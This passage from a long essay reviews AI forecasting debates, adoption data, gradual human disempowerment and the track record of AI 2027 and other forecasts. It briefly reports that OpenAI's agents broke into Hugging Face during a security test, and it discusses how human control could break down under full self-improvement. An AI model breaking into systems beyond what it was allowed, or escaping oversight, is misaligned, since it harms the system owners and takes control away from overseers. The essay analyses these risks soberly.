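That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They disagreed about whether a laboratory could build it. Narayanan and Kapoor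 thought it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace.

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study these questions. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on their research agenda is to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They don't think such AI exists yet. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

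Kapoor and colleagues still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they now put more emphasis on speeding up that change. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. If a drug took five years to discover and seven to test, using AI to cut discovery to six months would reduce the total from 12 years to 7.5. Even instant discovery would save only another six months, whereas also halving the testing time would reduce the total to four years. They criticise both people who identify such a bottleneck and stop there and people who expect superintelligence to remove it.

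Narayanan's view has changed most on control. In 2025, he and Kapoor argued that people needn't worry so much about the speed of AI development because they could act when AI was deployed. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that human control could break down with "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. He suggested that regulating this process would be more useful than limiting compute. Such regulation would apply during development, before the AI was deployed.

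Narayanan hasn't accepted the rest of the intelligence explosion argument. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies ship software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users are much better off.

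### What the 2026 figures show

Three surveys cover AI adoption in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports the Census Bureau's figures for American businesses in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup (2026) surveyed American employees for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, and McKinsey (2026) surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | 25% |
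| US computing and publishing firms that use AI | over 60% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Companies in McKinsey's survey reporting any effect on operating profit | 37%, unchanged |

Many people have tried AI, but far fewer rely on it. If it made every daily user 20% more productive and did nothing for anyone else, total output would rise by only about 3%, assuming daily users produce as much as other workers. Economists still disagree about whether they can detect even that much. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI and is weak evidence of whether AI helps its users.

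The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain part of the fall. Among experienced workers, radiologists once looked easy to replace, but their employment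 and wages have risen, according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

These figures fit the slow view well but are a weak test of it. AI 2027 also expected AI to behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, so neither side predicted a transformed economy by now. The surveys also reflect decisions that companies made before the most capable models of late 2026 came out. A better test would be whether companies still rely on people for a job several years after AI can do all of it.

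### AI companies adopt AI first

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI 2027 team in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay was based on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. People can use a general-purpose chatbot without waiting for their institution to buy anything. While hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This may be one reason the share of American employees who use AI is about twice the share of businesses that do.

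Alexander thinks that, at first, only adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces will matter much. AI companies face few rules about using their own models, and their staff are unusually good at using them. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled supports his view, because the speedup did not appear in national productivity figures.

Economic statistics would not reveal even a large speedup in AI research. If 10,000 AI researchers each became ten times as productive, they would add the equivalent of 90,000 workers. The American workforce is more than 160 million, so the gain would be about 0.05%, far too small to notice. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore little evidence that AI research is slow. Both sides agree in the joint statement that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

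Alexander's reply is less convincing about what happens next. He expects superintelligence to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. He also thinks AI could need fewer real-world trials because it could learn from far less data, much as a teenager learns to drive in a few months. Both are possible, but some delays would remain. Better AI could choose drugs that were more likely to pass their trials, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take at least five years.

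Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harm comes from deployment has also become harder to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, with no customer involved. Controls that apply only when a hospital or bank adopts a product would not have prevented the break-in.

### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a default path on which adopting AI causes people as a whole to lose their influence, even if each AI does just what its owner asks. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI plotting against people.

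One argument is that AI could weaken two ways people keep institutions working for them. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn money by working. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also have to meet minimum wage, safety and tax rules for human workers but face few such costs for AI. Once companies and students expect AI to take over a field, they have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes people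 easier to replace. The fall in hiring of young people could be an early sign of this, though it has other possible causes.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Their total pay rises from 60 to 100, but they have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 3%, pay drops to 30, and AI companies may also have bid up the price of land and energy. People might then struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. In a simple model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the rising wages of radiologists are not much reassurance.

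**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI writes, recommends and increasingly consumes a society's culture, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. AI can also test messages far faster than people learn to resist them. Many people could have good reasons to let patient, affectionate AI companions into their lives, and those companions would then influence what they believe.

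Governments have funded schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages could end up in a similar position. Police and soldiers can also limit a ruler's power by refusing orders, but automated forces might not refuse. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to choose, draft and interpret laws.

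These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also create new problems. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would replace lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

### Could people stay in charge?

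Owning AI companies might protect people even if they had no work. Shareholders would receive the profits and could replace managers who ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people wealthy, but owners who can't follow what their companies are doing may have little control. Many people also own few or no shares, so they would need the state to redistribute some of the profits.

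Voting is a stronger objection, because people can vote whether or not their work is needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a state can keep serving its citizens when it needs their taxes less. But Norway still needed people to run its government, economy and army, and there is no example yet of a democracy that needed its citizens for none of these.

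Laws could require a person to approve important decisions, or tax AI as heavily as labour. Like a limit on the pace of AI development, such a law would bind every company in a country but not companies abroad. A government that kept people in charge of its army might fear losing to one that didn't, so a rule like this would probably need international agreement.

AI advice could help people keep up. A voter with a trustworthy AI adviser could understand complicated laws, notice when an institution stopped serving her and find others who wanted to change it. This depends on who controls the adviser and whether it has the intended aims. Even honest advice might not end the competitive pressure to replace people with AI. A chief executive's adviser could correctly tell her that the company would lose its business if it kept human managers.

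In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with almost no resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements, strikes and changes in public attitudes. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before such AI arrives. The AI employees' call for a coordinated slowdown and the bills in Congress are early examples of resistance, although none of the bills has become law. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as people lose economic power, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. If so, resistance is most likely to work while companies and governments still depend on people.

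The two forecasts differ mainly on whether companies and states will keep depending on people. If Narayanan is right that people will keep the work nobody can specify as a task, companies and states will still need them, and much of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe will stall. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly deny, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that AGI promises "truly post-human bureaucracy". If AI also learns to do the work that nobody can specify, slow adoption will only delay people's loss of influence.

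Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Workers' share has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be a clear warning. The fraction of decisions made by AI might give an earlier warning, because a company can hand its decisions to AI long before it stops paying people.

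## How well have these forecasts done so far?

Most default-path forecasts can't be fully checked yet, because their main events are predicted for 2027 or later. But the forecasters also made many smaller predictions that can already be checked. In these, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow, and some expected governments and the public to react sooner than they did.

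### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1x means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5x means that it was half as fast. For example, AI 2027 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the expected 13, or a pace of about 0.2x.

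Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%, because they thought compute was a weaker indicator of progress than direct measures of ability. Their reason is sensible, but someone who disagreed could raise the estimate by almost 20 points with the same data.

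AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff that runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. The estimate may have risen partly because they stopped grading the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. They calculated that at a 75% pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

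The data are weakest for the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. In August, this speedup was much further behind schedule than most of the other measures. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of schedule. AI can't have improved that much in three months, so at least one of these estimates must have been badly wrong.

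### Coding on schedule, China not

The table combines results from the group's two gradings, Todd's October comparison of forecasts, and an MIT Technology Review check summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | On schedule |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
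| Leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| American rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months, by the group's estimate in February |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on the ECI |
| China merges its AI research into one effort in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
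| Stock market rises 30% in 2026 | It didn't |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No such protest |

The scenario was most accurate about technology and money and least accurate about what governments and the public would do. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention. They had graded that forecast with a survey that shows no increase, although they think people talk about AI much more than they did a year ago. They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than the company in the scenario was at the same stage.

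The fictional committee keeps using a suspect model partly out of fear of losing to China's centralised programme. If the technology arrives on time but the predicted political events don't, the later parts of the story could unfold quite differently.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the AI 2027 team's models before publication and reached a much later median date than the team for a superhuman coder, 2032, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. For most of 2025 this looked like the better forecast. In October, FutureSearch (2025) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had described the bottleneck for coding agents as "Actually making it work". By January 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had all moved their dates later.

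Then coding agents improved quickly, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again by about a year and a half. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its median only from 2032 to 2031. It's too early to tell which forecast is more accurate, since no superhuman coder has arrived and 2032 is years away. When other forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's date, they were changing their opinions, which isn't independent evidence that the date is right. Part of the gap also comes from different assumptions, because FutureSearch's forecast allows for government intervention, whereas the AI Futures Project now assumes none.

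FutureSearch was struck by how closely the news resembled the AI 2027 scenario. Claude Mythos Preview became a very capable hacker as a side effect of getting better at code, much as the fictional Agent-1 does, and Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to it. Other parallels are looser. In the story, the leading company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch likens this to the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms, a designation that a judge blocked. But AI 2027 has the government working closely with the leading company, so the dispute could equally count as a miss. Dated numbers are a better test, because a long story gives readers many chances to find a match.

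### The record of What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the main reason people took AI 2027 seriously. In it, he correctly predicted several major developments, including the spread of chatbots and the chip restrictions, but his timing was less reliable. For example, he expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy at a high level in 2025, and Meta achieved this in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to play a large role, but they have mattered less than he predicted.

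This is an unusually good record for a five-year forecast written before ChatGPT. There is some selection bias, because people remember the 2021 essay that did well and forget the others. But luck is a much less likely explanation for a whole sequence of correct predictions than for one, so the essay is still evidence of skill. Its forecast ends before AI research is automated, so we can't use it to judge how well Kokotajlo forecasts that stage.

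### What surveys of researchers show

Surveyed researchers have consistently given later dates than the scenario writers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Grace et al., 2023) was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. Its median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier, and its median for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164.

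Those two answers are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines. That can't be the full explanation, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. The wording probably changed what people pictured. The automation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about which occupation would be among the last to be automated, so respondents probably had the hardest jobs in mind and gave a later date.

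Smaller choices in wording and analysis also affect the results. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. A median of 2047 should therefore be read as roughly mid-century when the question is about tasks, and the 13-year shift in one survey is more informative than the date itself.

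The surveys' short-term record is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and judged the experts' timing about right overall. Forecasts about mathematics did much worse. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

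### How panels and platforms have scored

Forecasting platforms give earlier dates than the researchers' survey, while expert panels give similar ones. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave median AGI dates of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) in April and May. To count as AGI, a system must beat 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, and most panellists must agree that it exists. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast, the overall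 chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That happens in about 2057, between the experts' median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065.

Several groups' short-term forecasts now have results.

| Who and when | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | It did |
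| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.3% | It did |
| 421 survey respondents, around the start of 2025 | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| The same | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

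The 2022 figures come from a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These errors are largely a single mistake, since anyone who underestimated language models would have missed on all four benchmarks. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including ones about climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple extension of the trend.

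Metaculus has a longer record on AI, though not an especially good one. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites two earlier analyses of it. One found weak, inconclusive signs that Metaculus forecasts of AI progress were too early, and the other found that Metaculus was less accurate on some AI questions than on other subjects.

So far, people's accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks has been little help in judging who is right about AGI. People who expect the same scores can still disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. In the tournament, accuracy had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reports the survey of 421 people, found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

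Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He lists conditional questions among the types still to be tested, and forecasts of the default path are conditional.

### Should anyone trust the forecasters?

The team behind AI 2027 graded its own predictions, choosing which ones to count and how to average them. Outside checks suggest that this didn't inflate the result much. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that by September 2025 reality was about a month behind the scenario on predictions made only about five months ahead, a pace of roughly 80%. Newsroom America reports that Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable claims, put the pace at about 70% until shortly before December 2026. One of the team's choices also lowered its grade. The team had overestimated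 how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, so later uplift still looked far behind even though it had grown. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) said this was arguably unfair to the forecast.

A harder problem is that forecasters learn from one another. FutureSearch met the AI 2027 team in Berkeley and adapted the team's models for its own forecast, and nearly everyone relies on METR's time horizons. If ten forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is about a third of one forecaster's (1/√10), but if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 80% (√(0.6 + 0.4/10)). Ten similar dates from people who read the same charts are therefore little more informative than one. Sarma and colleagues reply that surveys, markets and models based on compute have all moved toward earlier dates, and that agreement between different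 methods is stronger evidence. Their argument holds for the direction of the change, although the same impressive products probably influenced all three.

Company leaders have a reason to say that AGI is near, because it attracts investors and staff. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The case for AGI by 2030* includes the objection that nobody listens to tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) partly supports this objection. Of five well-known predictions it had settled by September, four had failed, including ones by Amodei, Musk and Altman about 2025. But Todd found that over 18 months company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. Someone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. These results are compatible, because a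 prediction with a strict deadline fails even if the event happens only slightly late. Leaders also see models before the public does, so adding some months to their forecasts is better than ignoring them.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that influential models increasingly shape investment in AI. If a forecast of AGI by 2028 persuades investors to pay for larger data centres, it makes that date more likely. It could also alarm governments into a slowdown that prevents the predicted outcome, as the AI 2027 team wants. A forecast conditional on the default path partly avoids the second problem, because a slowdown would mean the condition wasn't met. It doesn't avoid the first, since extra investment is part of the default path. The effect is limited, though, because whether a training method works or a theorem is true doesn't depend on how much is invested.

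### Are forecasters updating or just wavering?

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to late 2029 and then to late 2027 in 16 months, and Lifland's also moved later and then earlier. The number of revisions alone doesn't show whether the forecasts are any good, since a forecaster who never revised as the evidence changed would be worse. Still, critics can reasonably question whether dates that move this much contain any information.

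Forecast dates sometimes move later even when forecasters haven't changed their minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Her median wait is about six and a half years. Each year that AGI doesn't arrive, her median wait stays the same, so her median date moves a year later.

Nobody should be able to predict the direction of a good forecaster's next revision. If she expects that next spring she will move her AGI date earlier, she already has a reason to move it now. Forecasters who keep underestimating benchmarks and revising upwards fail this test. The AI Futures Project does better on it, having revised in both directions.

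We can also check forecasts by how much they move. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in her probability *p* that AGI arrives by 2030 should add up, on average, to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which measures her remaining uncertainty. If she goes from 50% to 70%, 40%, 65% and back to 50%, the total is 0.215 (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0225). That is close to the 0.25 expected of someone who goes from 50% to certainty, but she is as uncertain as when she started. One such series could be chance, but several would suggest that she is reacting to noise.

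The AI Futures Project said it revised its forecast in April 2026 partly because time horizons were doubling faster than it had thought, and METR's November figure supports that. Its earlier revision, which moved the forecast to later dates, came mostly from rebuilding the model. Progress then sped up, so that revision looks worse in hindsight.
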